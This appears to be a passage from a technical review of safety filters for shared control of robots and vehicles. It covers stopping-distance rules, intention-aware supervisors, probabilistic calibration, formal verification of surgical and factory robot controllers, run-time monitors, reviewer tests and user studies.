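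The other three assumptions in the table concern quantities that really are uncertain. If each reaches its worst value on one trip in a hundred, independently of the others, all three do so together on one trip in a million. A rule that assumes all three worst values at once then slows the car on every trip to guard against a combination that hardly ever happens. But worst cases often have a common cause, which weakens this argument. For example, rain makes the road slippery and can also make people hurry across it with their heads down.

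Delay alone can remove every safe state. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) studied a car whose commands take effect ten time steps late. The controller could keep the car within its limits if it knew the disturbances eight steps in advance, but with any shorter preview, the controlled invariant set was empty.

Hidden areas can be just as restrictive. Suppose a person may step out from behind a parked van 1.5 m to the side of the car's path and walk at up to 2 m/s. The person reaches the path after 0.75 seconds. By then the front of the car must either have passed that point or be able to stop before it, and this requires

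v ≤ 2b(0.75 s − t).

With automatic braking after 0.2 seconds, the limit is 24 km/h. If the designer assumes a walking speed of 1.4 m/s instead, the limit rises to 38 km/h. If the operator has to brake after 1.5 seconds, the right-hand side is negative and no speed is safe. The car cannot pass any parked van at this distance, even though careful drivers routinely do. They accept a small risk that someone will step out, and look for feet under the van.

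### How a robot gets stuck in a doorway

Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast robots of different designs may drive when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, or 0.25 m away, as in a doorway. The robots in the table can accelerate as hard as they can brake.

| Acceleration and braking | Control cycle | Corridor, nothing else moves | Doorway, nothing else moves | Top speed of others | Corridor, others move | Doorway, others move |
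|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.025 s | 1.09 m/s | 0.47 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.05 s | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.85 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot with the strongest motor and brakes stays still in the doorway because it has a gap of only 0.25 m. It needs 0.42 m before it may accelerate at full strength from rest, to allow for the other party's approach during one control cycle and the stop that follows.

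However, the object 0.25 m away is usually the door frame. If the robot assumes a separate top speed for each obstacle, with zero for the frame, it may drive through the doorway at 0.63 m/s as long as people are far enough away. This adds the assumption that the robot never mistakes a person leaning on the frame for part of it.

If a person really is that close, the robot can still move if its controller calculates with the acceleration it is about to use instead of the maximum. By the formula of Mitsch and colleagues, it may then start at up to 0.47 m/s² and creep through at about 4 cm/s. In open space, the gain depends on the length of the control cycle. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the delivery robot, which drives at 2 m/s among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, needs 6 per cent less room to hold its speed than to accelerate fully. With a cycle of 0.5 seconds, it needs 20 per cent less.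 This method also assumes that the motor never accelerates the robot harder than the controller commanded.

### Assuming less than the worst

On machines where the operator's force adds to the automation's, the operator is often the largest source of conservativeness. In the straight-line example from Matni and Oishi, where the operator is as strong as the automation, the room needed to stop from speed 3 depends on how hard a push the designer allows for:

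| Largest opposing push, as a share of the operator's full strength | Room needed to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 4.5 |
| Nine-tenths | 15 |
| All of it | No distance is enough |

Lowering the bound on how hard the operator pushes from nine-tenths to two-thirds reduces the room needed by 70 per cent. The designer must then assume that the operator never exceeds the lower bound, unless an electronic link lets the automation enforce it.

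Measuring a disturbance is often less conservative than assuming its worst value. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation* lets the lane-keeping controller measure the curvature of the road ahead, so it can tolerate a wider range of bends. The controller then depends on a camera or map for accurate curvature values.

#### Estimating what other drivers intend

In *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications* (2019), Sahin, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Arizona State University apply the same idea to other drivers. Their supervisor oversees a driver who wants to overtake a car on a two-lane road. It must keep the two cars at least 10 m apart along the road unless they are in different lanes.

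The driver of the car in front is either aggressive or cautious. An aggressive driver matches the overtaking car's speed once that car is within 60 m, which makes passing harder. A cautious driver tends to keep a steady speed. The supervisor has no information about which type is driving, so it starts with a model that covers both. This model is very conservative because it lets the car in front change its speed instantly to any value between 0 and 33.5 m/s, which no real car can do.

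Sahin and colleagues calculated three robust controlled invariant sets in advance, one for this worst-case model and one for each kind of driver. They grew the worst-case set outward from the states in which the overtaking car is already in the left lane, which are safe because the other car never changes lane. They then grew the other two sets from the finished worst-case set, so both contain it.

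While the cars are driving, a program checks whether a cautious driver or an aggressive one could have produced the recent motion of the car in front. If one kind could not have, the driver must be the other kind, and the supervisor switches to the set for that kind. The switch is safe because the car is inside the worst-case set at that moment, and the larger set that replaces it contains the worst-case set.

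In simulation, the set for a cautious driver was visibly larger than the worst-case set. The set for an aggressive driver was almost the same size as the cautious one, but permitted different commands in some states. The supervisor prevented a crash by a simulated bad driver and rarely had to correct a careful one. Sahin and colleagues also recorded a person overtaking in a driving simulator without supervision, then checked which commands the supervisor would have overridden. Knowing the other driver's intention significantly reduced the number of these commands, but the paper shows this only in a graph of a single manoeuvre and does not state the size of the reduction.

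The safety proof assumes that the other driver follows one of the two models and never switches. Real drivers do switch, for example when they notice someone overtaking them. Once the program has classified a driver as cautious, it has no rule for reversing that classification. Adding a way back to the worst-case set would not fully solve the problem, because the car may already be in a state that only the larger set contains, where safety depends on the driver still being cautious.

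#### Adapting the bounds during the trip

*Safety with Agency* describes two further ways to avoid always planning for the worst human behaviour. Some researchers adjust the conditions under which a filter guarantees safety as the robot's certainty about the people around it changes. Others let the robot's planner predict when its own filter would intervene, so it can avoid situations in which an unlikely human action would force an abrupt override. The second approach leaves the filter's guarantee unchanged, so a wrong prediction reduces only speed or comfort.

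A filter that adapts its bounds has to be able to return to the cautious value before the danger arrives. Suppose the delivery robot needs 1.15 seconds to stop and a person nearby is standing still. If people can move at up to 2 m/s, the cautious rule allows for the person moving 2.3 m in that time. If the robot also assumes that nobody accelerates faster than 2 m/s², the person needs a second to reach top speed and can cover only 1.3 m. This reduces the required distance by a metre without requiring the robot to guess what the person wants. By contrast, a robot that lowers its bound because everyone has walked slowly for the past hour may not have left enough room to stop when a child runs.

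### Accepting a stated probability of failure

Engineers can also choose bounds that hold with high probability rather than always. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of taking the top speed of obstacles from a two-standard-deviation interval. If speeds follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of obstacles are faster than the upper end, which is a large share for a robot that meets hundreds of people a day.

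*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold of a learned filter from examples. In Mootz and colleagues' procedure, the developer collects n hazardous commands that were not used to train the filter, and the filter gives each a score, ideally a high one. The developer chooses δ, the maximum allowed probability that the filter accepts a hazardous command, and calculates k = δ(n + 1), rounded down. The kth lowest score becomes the threshold, and the filter refuses every command that scores at or above it.

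With 99 hazards and δ = 1 per cent, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score of any hazard. With δ = 10 per cent, k is 10 and the threshold rises to the tenth-lowest score, so the filter accepts more safe commands but also more hazards. The calculation needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, so δ = 0.1 per cent requires 999. *AnySafe* (2025) tested the effect of δ on a robot that sweeps objects, by replaying 15 sequences of actions with filters calibrated at 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Both filters prevented failures, and the 1 per cent filter intervened earlier and kept a larger margin.

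The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and it applies to each hazardous command separately. If an operator requests 100 hazardous commands in a year and the filter misses each with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss is 63 per cent. The guarantee also requires the hazards in the collection to resemble those in later use. Operators may drive differently once they know that a filter is active, which could make the collection unrepresentative.

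Park and colleagues apply the probability to the operator's freedom instead of to safety. Before passing on a command, their filter predicts the next state and draws random plans from there that each end in a standstill. If at least one plan is free of collisions, the filter accepts the command and stores that plan as the fallback, as in the planning cycle. Otherwise it carries out the stored fallback. If the model is exact and the first step is safe, failing to draw a collision-free plan when one exists can only cause a needless intervention.

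More samples make such interventions rarer. If more than 5 per cent of the plans that the filter could draw are safe, 90 independent draws have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing them all. However, if the only way out is a narrow gap that random plans almost never hit, the filter will stop the machine in front of it. Park and colleagues therefore steer their sampling towards several separate groups of safe plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. For a vehicle that carries people, this use of probability is preferable wherever the filter has enough computing time, because an error delays the passengers but does not injure anyone.

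### When a safe robot can still arrive

Measurements cannot rule out that a robot will get stuck in an untested situation. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove *progress*, meaning that a robot can reach its goal under the same kind of rules that keep it safe. Such proofs must assume limits on how others behave, because a person could block the robot forever by stepping in front of it each time it chooses a new path.

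In the simplest case, the robot drives along a straight, empty lane and has to stop within a distance Δ of a waypoint. It must not approach so fast that it could cross this region before it can stop. Its approach speed V_g therefore has to satisfy

V_g ε + V_g²/(2b) < 2Δ,

where ε is the control cycle and b the braking deceleration. The delivery robot, with ε = 0.1 s and b = 2 m/s², can stop within 10 cm of a waypoint if it approaches at no more than about 0.7 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues prove that at least one sequence of permitted commands then takes the robot into the region, and that no permitted sequence takes it beyond the far end.

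A proof that at least one run reaches the goal is a weak guarantee for an autonomous robot, because its controller could also brake forever. Mitsch and colleagues give a second controller, which must accelerate whenever it can do so without overshooting, and prove that every run arrives before a deadline. The deadline allows time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance at that speed, stop, and react once. For the delivery robot, which accelerates at 1 m/s², the deadline is 15.4 seconds when the waypoint region begins 10 m away. In shared control, the weaker guarantee is usually the right one because the operator decides where to go. The engineer needs to prove only that some sequence of operator commands gets through the filter and reaches the goal.

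Suppose a robot is 6 m from a crossing point and drives at 2 m/s, so it arrives in 3 seconds. A cart on the other path is 1.4 m from the same point. If the cart never goes slower than 0.5 m/s, it will pass the point within 2.8 seconds, so the robot may keep its speed. The robot may also go first if it would clear the point before the cart arrived, even if the cart accelerated as hard as it can. Otherwise, the robot slows down or waits.

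The proof requires a minimum speed for the cart because a cart that stops on the crossing blocks it permanently. Mitsch and colleagues also assume that the cart does not turn back after passing. More generally, they consider it reasonable for others to cross the robot's path or block it temporarily, but not to trap it in a corner. Two robots can also have incompatible goals, for instance if one must stay indefinitely at the place the other must reach.

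A deadline for the crossing depends heavily on the cart's minimum speed. If the robot waits 2 m before the crossing point, it needs up to 2.1 seconds to get there after the cart has passed. The deadline is then 4.9 seconds for a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s and 30 seconds for 0.05 m/s, and it grows without limit as the minimum speed approaches zero. The proof also covers only one cart. In a busy hospital corridor, a steady stream of people could keep the robot waiting even if each of them walks at a normal pace.

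Relying on the cart's minimum speed can also affect safety. Suppose the robot keeps its speed because it expects the cart to clear the crossing in time, but the cart breaks down on the crossing point after 2.8 seconds. The robot is then 0.4 m away and needs 1 m to stop. To avoid this, an engineer can require every command to pass the ordinary stopping test, which does not depend on the cart moving, and use the minimum speed only to prove that the robot's wait will end. If the cart then breaks down, the robot arrives late but does not hit it.

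## Checking that the guarantee holds on the real machine

A robot with a correct stopping rule can still hit a wall if a programmer made a mistake or the brakes are worn. "The robot can always stop in time" combines three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

- In the model, a robot that follows the rule never collides. A mathematical proof can establish this.
- The robot's software implements the rule. This takes a proof about the code, or reviews and tests.
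- The real robot moves as the model says. Only measurements can support this, and they have to continue while the robot is in use.

### Proving the rule with a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and carries out many of the simpler steps itself. Mitsch and colleagues used one called KeYmaera, which can handle a controller's separate decisions and the robot's continuous motion in a single model. For a robot among fixed obstacles, the model has the form

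(control; motion)*,

where the star means that the two parts repeat any number of times. In the control part, the robot does one of three things:

- It brakes at b, which the model always permits.
- It stays where it is, if it is already at rest.
- It accelerates at A on a new curve, if the gap to the obstacle passes the stopping-distance test.

In the motion part, position and speed follow differential equations, which state how fast each quantity changes. This part can last any length of time up to one control cycle, ε. The model does not specify which permitted choice the robot makes, so the proof must cover all of them.

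The statement to prove is

start → [(control; motion)*] gap > 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". Nobody can check infinitely many runs one by one, so the proof uses the invariant gap > v²/(2b). The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that every cycle preserves it, and that it implies a positive gap. The last of these follows because v²/(2b) is never negative.

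The middle part needs a separate argument for each control choice. Let v be the speed at the start of the cycle and t the time since then.

| Choice | Distance covered by time t | Stopping distance at time t | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | vt − bt²/2 | (v − bt)²/(2b) | v²/(2b) |
| Stay at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate | vt + At²/2 | (v + At)²/(2b) | v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt) |

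The invariant still holds if the gap at the start of the cycle was larger than the sum in the last column. For braking and staying at rest, this condition is the invariant itself. For acceleration, the sum is largest at t = ε, where it equals the distance the test required.

On a curve, the exact solution of the robot's equations of motion contains sines and cosines, which make the arithmetic much harder for a theorem prover. Mitsch and colleagues avoid solving the equations by using *differential invariants*, facts that stay true throughout the motion and that KeYmaera can prove from the rates of change alone. One is that the robot stays inside a growing square around its starting point, because each side moves outwards at the robot's current speed and the robot cannot move faster than that in any direction.

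Readers should check the starting condition of a safety theorem as carefully as its conclusion. For fixed obstacles, the condition Mitsch and colleagues print requires the robot to start at rest but doesn't rule out that it is already touching an obstacle. A robot that starts in contact would meet the printed condition and immediately violate the conclusion. The file that KeYmaera checked presumably contains the missing condition, so a reviewer should read that file as well as the article.

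### What a proof attempt found in a surgical robot

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, examined a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon holds a tool rigidly linked to the robot, which measures the surgeon's force and moves the tool faster when the surgeon pushes harder. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted space with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The tool moves freely in the middle of this space, meets growing resistance within a distance D of a boundary, and should stop at the boundary.

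An earlier version, which its developers had tried on a cadaver, slowed the tool near a boundary even when the surgeon was pulling it away. The designers therefore introduced a new rule,

v_new = v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n,

where v is the tool's velocity, d its distance from the boundary and n the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The rule removes part of the perpendicular motion, and all of it at the boundary, but leaves motion along the boundary unchanged. With several boundaries, the controller applies the rule for each in turn. The designers knew that the calculation was irregular where boundaries meet at acute angles, but not whether this mattered in practice.

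Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a controller that responds instantly, and proved it safe for one boundary in two dimensions. They could not extend this model to an arbitrary number of boundaries, because the controller would have to run a complete program loop at every instant of the motion, which the logic does not allow and no computer could do. This difficulty led them to notice that the assumption of an instant response was false. The real controller can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a fast tool could cross the whole zone of resistance in that time. They redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path over the coming cycle.

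The redesigned controller was safe for one boundary, but an attempt to prove it safe for several failed and led to a counterexample. In the counterexample, two boundaries form a 45-degree wedge, with a horizontal one below the tool and a sloping one above it. The tool is at the tip of the wedge, and the surgeon pushes it horizontally outwards at 10 mm/s. This motion is parallel to the lower boundary, so the controller does not correct for it. For the sloping boundary, the controller removes the perpendicular part of the motion. The tool then slides along the slope, moving outwards and downwards at 5 mm/s each, and passes through the lower boundary. If the controller handles the boundaries in the opposite order, the tool passes through the sloping one instead.

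The solution was to multiply the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting part of it. Reducing the factor shortens the tool's movement without turning it, so the new end point lies between the starting point and the previous end point. Both points are on the permitted side of every flat boundary the controller has already handled, so the new end point is too. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this version safe for any number of boundaries in three dimensions. The proof has 156,024 steps and took 70 minutes to check on a laptop.

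The new controller restricts the surgeon slightly more, because when the surgeon pushes at an angle against a boundary, the robot also slows the tool's motion along that boundary. The proof assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate during each cycle and that the controller knows this rate when the cycle begins. A sudden jerk within the 18.2-millisecond cycle would violate that assumption, although the paper describes the guarantee as covering all possible inputs. An engineer could account for jerks by bounding how much the force can change in one cycle and stopping the tool early enough to allow for that change.

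### From the rule to the program

Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety*, verified most of a C program that keeps driverless factory vehicles from hitting fixed obstacles. The program uses the vehicle's measured speed and turning rate to calculate a safety zone containing every point the vehicle could touch while braking to a stop. The vehicle stops if a laser scanner detects an obstacle in this zone.

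The researchers used Isabelle, a theorem prover in which a person writes the main steps of a proof and the computer checks them. For each C function they verified, they wrote a contract that states what must be true before the function runs, what will be true afterwards and which parts of memory it may change. The contract for the zone calculation requires the result to contain the whole braking area. They then proved that the code meets its contracts and that errors such as division by zero cannot occur.

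Not every part received the same treatment:

| What needs to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The braking formula follows from the physical assumptions | Proof on paper |
| The code calculates that formula | Proof in Isabelle |
| The zone contains the whole braking area, including measurement errors | Proof in Isabelle for the core of the calculation |
| The code converts the zone correctly into the scanner's format | Proof on paper and tests |
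| The main function combines all the steps correctly | Proof on paper and tests |
| Numbers do not overflow, and rounding does no harm | Tests |
| The compiler and processor work, and the program finishes in time | Left to whoever builds the vehicle |

Isabelle proofs cover 29 of the 39 functions. Täubig and colleagues agreed with the certification authority to leave out the other ten because the project was running out of time.

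The physical assumptions are quite strong. The vehicle must stay on the same curve while it brakes, and every speed reading must be within its stated error of the true speed. The brakes must also work equally well always and everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover wear or wet patches unless the braking measurements already reflect them.

The German certification body TÜV Süd stated in a letter that the software's development had followed the safety standard IEC 61508 at safety integrity level 3 out of 4. Collision avoidance on such vehicles typically needs level 2. The letter covers the software that calculates the zone but not its integration into a vehicle. TÜV Süd also accepted the assumption that obstacles are fixed, reasoning that able-bodied factory workers do not deliberately step in front of a moving vehicle. That assumption would be a poor one in a hospital corridor full of patients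 and visitors.

The calculation does not depend on who is driving, so with one change it could also protect a machine that has an operator. The program treats the vehicle's speed as constant until the brakes act, but an operator may be accelerating. Because the program accepts a range of speeds, the engineer can enter the highest speed the vehicle could reach before the brakes act. For the delivery robot, this is 2.1 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

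The verification took about 30 person-months, not counting the development of the tools. Two experienced industrial managers estimated 12 and 87 person-months for developing and certifying the same software conventionally. Two estimates are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a proof is practical for a program of about 2,800 lines. Modern motion planners and neural networks are far larger. For these, Täubig and colleagues recommend verifying only a small program that checks each result and switches to a safe mode if the result is not good enough. The planning cycle with a stored fallback stop suits this approach, since only the check and the stored stop need proof.

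### Monitoring the real motion

A formal proof cannot show that a robot's brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². A *run-time monitor* is a small program that compares the robot's commands and measured motion with the model while the robot is in use, and triggers the fallback stop if they don't match. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to derive monitors from their proofs, so that the monitor checks the conditions the proof assumes.

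For the delivery robot, a monitor could check three things in every cycle:

- any command to accelerate has passed the stopping-distance test;
- no more than 0.1 seconds have passed since the last decision;
- the speed and position have changed as the model predicts, within the error of the sensors.

The monitor works well when the brakes are intact. For example, if the controller crashes, the monitor can start the stop as soon as a decision is overdue. But weak brakes weaken any stop the monitor triggers.

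Suppose the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², 20 per cent less than the model assumes. As in the earlier example of a heavy load, the filter starts full braking 1 m from the wall, but the robot needs 1.25 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it hits the wall.

The monitor cannot detect the fault immediately. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, so a smaller deviation could be measurement error alone. Under full braking, the robot's speed deviates from the model by another 0.04 m/s each cycle, so the monitor detects the fault after three cycles, or 0.3 seconds. By then the robot is 0.47 m from the wall but needs 0.72 m to stop.

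Whether the monitor can help depends on when the robot first brakes and on why the brakes are weak:

| Situation at 2 m/s | When the monitor detects the fault | Distance left | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes deliver 80% of every command, and the operator brakes at half strength from 3 m | After 0.6 s | 1.94 m | 0.72 m | The fallback stop succeeds |
| Worn brakes deliver 80% of every command, and the robot first brakes at 1 m, fully | After 0.3 s | 0.47 m | 0.72 m | The robot hits the wall |
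| A wet floor limits braking to 1.6 m/s², and the robot brakes fully at 1 m after earlier gentle braking | 0.3 s into full braking | 0.47 m | 0.72 m | The robot hits the wall |

On the wet floor, gentle braking at 1 m/s² works as the model predicts, because the tyres still have enough grip. Braking departs from the model only when the robot tries to brake harder than the floor allows, which may not happen until an emergency.

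Less accurate sensors delay detection further. If the speed errors were twice as large, the monitor would need 0.6 seconds of full braking to detect the problem, and by then the robot would be only 9 cm from the wall. Setting the threshold below the sensor error would give an earlier alarm, but the robot would also stop when nothing was wrong.

The safest solution is to assume 1.6 m/s² from the start, although this makes the robot slower near obstacles. Another option is to measure the deceleration by braking fully in a clear area at the start of each shift and whenever the load or floor changes, then use that value with a margin. A separate emergency brake could also help, but in the case with full braking at 1 m, it would have to add at least 0.85 m/s² immediately after the monitor detects the fault.

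### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer who did not build the machine should receive the written requirement with all its assumed numbers, and try to show that some of them are wrong. These tests cover the most important ones:

1. **Brakes by load and surface.** Stop the machine from its top speed and from lower speeds, with the lightest and heaviest loads, on every floor and on the steepest permitted ramp. Include the worst combinations, such as a full load on a wet ramp, and repeat some stops with hot brakes. The assumed braking value must be lower than every result. Even 59 stops in a row that meet the assumed value are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure in one stop out of 20, so the assumption needs a margin.
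2. **Braking in a turn.** Täubig and colleagues calculate braking on curves from measurements on a straight line. Check this on the real machine, especially if it has a trailer or a high centre of gravity.
3. **Total delay.** Measure the time from the moment an obstacle appears to the moment the machine begins to slow down. This has to include the age of the sensor data, the computing time and the reaction of the brakes. Use the longest delay under the heaviest computing load, because the average is no protection in the worst case. At 2 m/s, every additional 0.1 seconds costs 0.2 m.
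4. **Sensor dropouts.** While the machine is moving, cover each sensor, disconnect it, and make it repeat its last reading. A repeated reading is the hardest to detect because it looks valid. If the laser scanner freezes for half a second, the delivery robot drives 1 m without new information. For position sensors that fail intermittently, Mitsch and colleagues prove a longer safe distance, which the engineer can use if such failures are unavoidable.
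5. **An operator who opposes the correction.** Hold the joystick fully forward while the filter brakes, and try every override button and change of mode. If the operator's force adds to the automation's, let a strong person push against the correction, and measure how much braking remains. On a tool with virtual boundaries, push into the corners where boundaries meet at acute angles, and jerk the tool in the middle of a control cycle.
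6. **A deliberate fault.** Reduce the braking force by 20 per cent in front of a soft obstacle and record when the monitor reacts. This tests the monitor and also shows how much distance is left when it triggers the stop.

More braking tests can also shrink an oversized safety zone. In simulation, Täubig and colleagues found that a program given only one braking measurement calculated a zone up to 39 per cent larger than necessary for straight driving. The excess fell to 12 per cent with two measurements and 1 per cent with nine.

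### What standards say about stopping and overrides

IEC 61508 applies to programmable safety systems in many industries. As Täubig and colleagues describe it, the standard sets requirements for each phase of development, and engineers must trace every safety requirement down to the code. It contains little concrete advice on what those safety requirements should be. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still choose a braking value that is wrong for the site, unless someone checks that value.

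Standards for automated road vehicles cover the end of a stop in more detail. Brettin, Salem and colleagues quote SAE J3016, which defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 also calls for a fallback when an automated vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. ISO 34503 requires a vehicle at the edge of those conditions to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive.

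SAE J3016 excludes the loss of a remote operator's connection from these rules. For that case it refers to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it treats as different from reaching a minimal risk condition and outside its scope. A manufacturer therefore cannot use J3016 to show that a stop after a lost connection is acceptable.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues quote no passage that covers what a vehicle should do if the operator opposes a stop. ISO 34503 permits handing over to a person, which could undo the guarantee if that person's commands then bypass the filter. The engineer's written requirement should therefore specify who may cancel a stop, at what speeds, and which checks still apply to the commands that follow.

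## Testing the system with human operators

Only trials with human operators can show how often people switch the filter off, misunderstand a correction and push against it, or become so used to the filter that they stop looking out for obstacles. A proof cannot show this, even if it covers every command an operator might give. *Safety with Agency* gives the example of lane-keeping assistants, which make cars leave their lanes less often but can also bounce them from one lane marking to the other. Some drivers lose confidence in the assistant and switch it off.

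Earlier sections described the filters used in the racing, maze and robot-arm trials. Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested a real four-legged robot that walks towards a known goal while the operator steers it with a joystick (*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a car that helps its driver steer round a sudden obstacle and uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to determine when to help (*Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*).

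| Study | People | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety with Agency* | 83, in three groups | Race a car in a simulator | Smooth filter (29 people), last-resort filter (29), no filter (25) |
| Chaubey and colleagues | 66, each in both conditions | Steer a simulated robot through a maze to a series of goals | One-step filter, no filter |
| Guler and colleagues | 10, each in six conditions | Move three cubes into a basket with a simulated arm in virtual reality | Barrier, penalty or no obstacle avoidance, each with and without blending |
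| Sambhus and colleagues | 10, each in both conditions | Walk a real robot between ten cylinders | Blended control, manual control |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recordings of four drivers, then a modelled driver | Steer round a sudden obstacle | Three learned steering controllers |

### Fewer failures where people were failing

Participants in the racing trial drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter or none, and another five minutes without help. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so expecting help could not explain a difference between the groups. Drivers with the smooth filter hardly ever failed, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, which is plausible because both used the same learned safety value. No two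 groups differed significantly in collisions with the other car. The collision count for unassisted drivers may be too low, because many overtook too fast in unsuitable places and ended up off the track instead.

With the filter on, nobody collided in the maze, and people finished significantly faster. Chaubey and colleagues calculated unassisted times only from collision-free driving, so delays after collisions do not explain the difference. They report significance levels but not how many seconds people saved.

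A user also guided a 19 mm peg on a real robot arm through passages 32 mm wide. In five trials, the arm stayed clear of the walls. The filter changed the user's commands only near the walls and at the speed limit. This shows that the filter can run on real hardware, but there were no unassisted trials for comparison. The test also provides little evidence about emergency stops, because the arm moved at no more than 5 cm/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it needed just over 1 mm to stop.

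The virtual-reality trial had 300 attempts, five per person in each condition. An attempt failed if it took longer than three minutes or involved more than five collisions. In most conditions people succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, and Guler and colleagues found no significant differences in success. Blending with a penalty for nearby obstacles had a lower average success rate but appeared fast because the researchers timed only the successful attempts. Collisions were fewest when the arm used the barrier to avoid obstacles and did not blend in commands of its own.

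Assistance did not measurably improve safety on the legged robot. Each participant made two manual runs, two shared runs and one run past ropes that the robot's laser scanner could not detect, and none of the 50 runs ended in a collision. The robot's smallest distance from an obstacle averaged 0.44 m with assistance and 0.45 m without (p = 0.71). If the 20 runs in each condition are independent, these figures are compatible with assistance reducing this distance by up to 8 cm or increasing it by up to 6 cm.

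The smallest distances, 0.25 m with assistance and 0.16 m without, look more favourable but are measured to the centre of a cylinder with a radius of 0.125 m. At 0.16 m, the cylinder's surface would have been only 3.5 cm from the point that represents the robot, less than half the width of the robot's body. The videos show no contact, so the position estimate must have been wrong. Sambhus and colleagues explain that a typical heading error could shift the estimated position of an obstacle 5 m away by about 15 cm, more than the difference between the two smallest distances.

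The same assistance did help in simulation. When the most rational modelled operator drove alone, the robot came closer to an obstacle than the intended minimum of 0.5 m in all ten runs, and with assistance it did so in none. The operator model accounts only for the next step, while people plan a route around the cylinders. A safety filter cannot reduce collisions if operators already avoid them all, so a trial has to include situations in which unassisted operators fail.

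### Whether people still feel in control

Drivers in the racing trial rated two statements about their sense of control, "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted". Drivers with the smooth filter reported significantly more control than drivers with the last-resort filter, whose ratings fell from their first session. Since both filters evaluated danger the same way, the difference most likely comes from how they made corrections. The smooth filter's corrections were more frequent but smaller, so drivers seem to mind large corrections more than frequent ones.

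Drivers without a filter reported the most control. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the smooth-filter group, and *Safety with Agency* concludes that the smooth filter does not compromise the sense of control. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss. With groups of 29 and 25 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. To show that a filter does not reduce the sense of control, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, and then show that the real loss is smaller.

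In the maze, participants agreed significantly more with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on, even though the robot carried out every command within its limits only when the filter was off. People presumably judged whether the robot went where they meant it to go, so a high rating does not show that the filter left their commands unchanged. Chaubey and colleagues also used a single statement to measure how safe people felt, and they treat it as their measure of trust.

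In the virtual-reality trial, some participants preferred no help at all, and others preferred blending with the barrier. According to the abstract, participants reported more safety and trust with the full system. However, with ten people, none of the differences in reported scores between conditions was significant, and the questionnaire described in the paper has no item on trust. Operators of the legged robot found manual control slightly easier to use, but nine out of ten would choose assistance for a long shift, such as eight hours a day.

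Operators' safety ratings are also a poor guide to actual safety. In the simulated navigation trial of *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), one assistance method had about the same collision rate as direct control, but participants rated it much less safe. Some participants complained that the paper's own method occasionally overrode them, and 2.7 per cent of its runs were not completed.

Overall, the trials suggest that people accept corrections if the filter starts from their own command and changes it as little as possible. Most of the evidence for this comes from the racing trial. Pooling the results would be misleading because the trials differ in their questions, their baselines and what they mean by "assistance", which can be a filter that only corrects or a robot that also walks to the goal by itself. The maze trial compares a filter only with no filter, so it cannot show whether another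 filter would have done as well. The participants were mostly students, engineers and other people from universities, and 77 per cent of those in the maze trial rarely used a joystick. Wheelchair users and professional remote drivers may judge corrections differently, since they would experience them every day.

### Surprise and opposing inputs

An emergency correction is most likely to startle the operator when it is late and large. In the racing trial, drivers with the last-resort filter rated their assistant as significantly less predictable than did drivers without a filter, who had no assistant to rate. The scale was also unreliable, because it combined a statement that the assistant's actions were predictable with one that they were sometimes surprising, and the answers to the two hardly matched. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items on a scale agree, was 0.175, and researchers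 usually want at least 0.70. Perhaps people can find an assistant predictable in general and still be surprised by it now and then. Either way, the trial does not show whether smooth corrections surprise people less. Both filter groups also saw every correction as arrows on the screen, and their results might have been worse without this display.

None of these studies directly measured whether people resisted a correction. The racing trial recorded the difference between the driver's command and the one the car received, but that difference can grow because the filter corrects more or because the driver resists. On the legged robot, any use of the joystick reduced the automation's share of the blend from 30 to 10 per cent. This avoids a struggle, but it also gives more control to an operator who is steering towards an obstacle.

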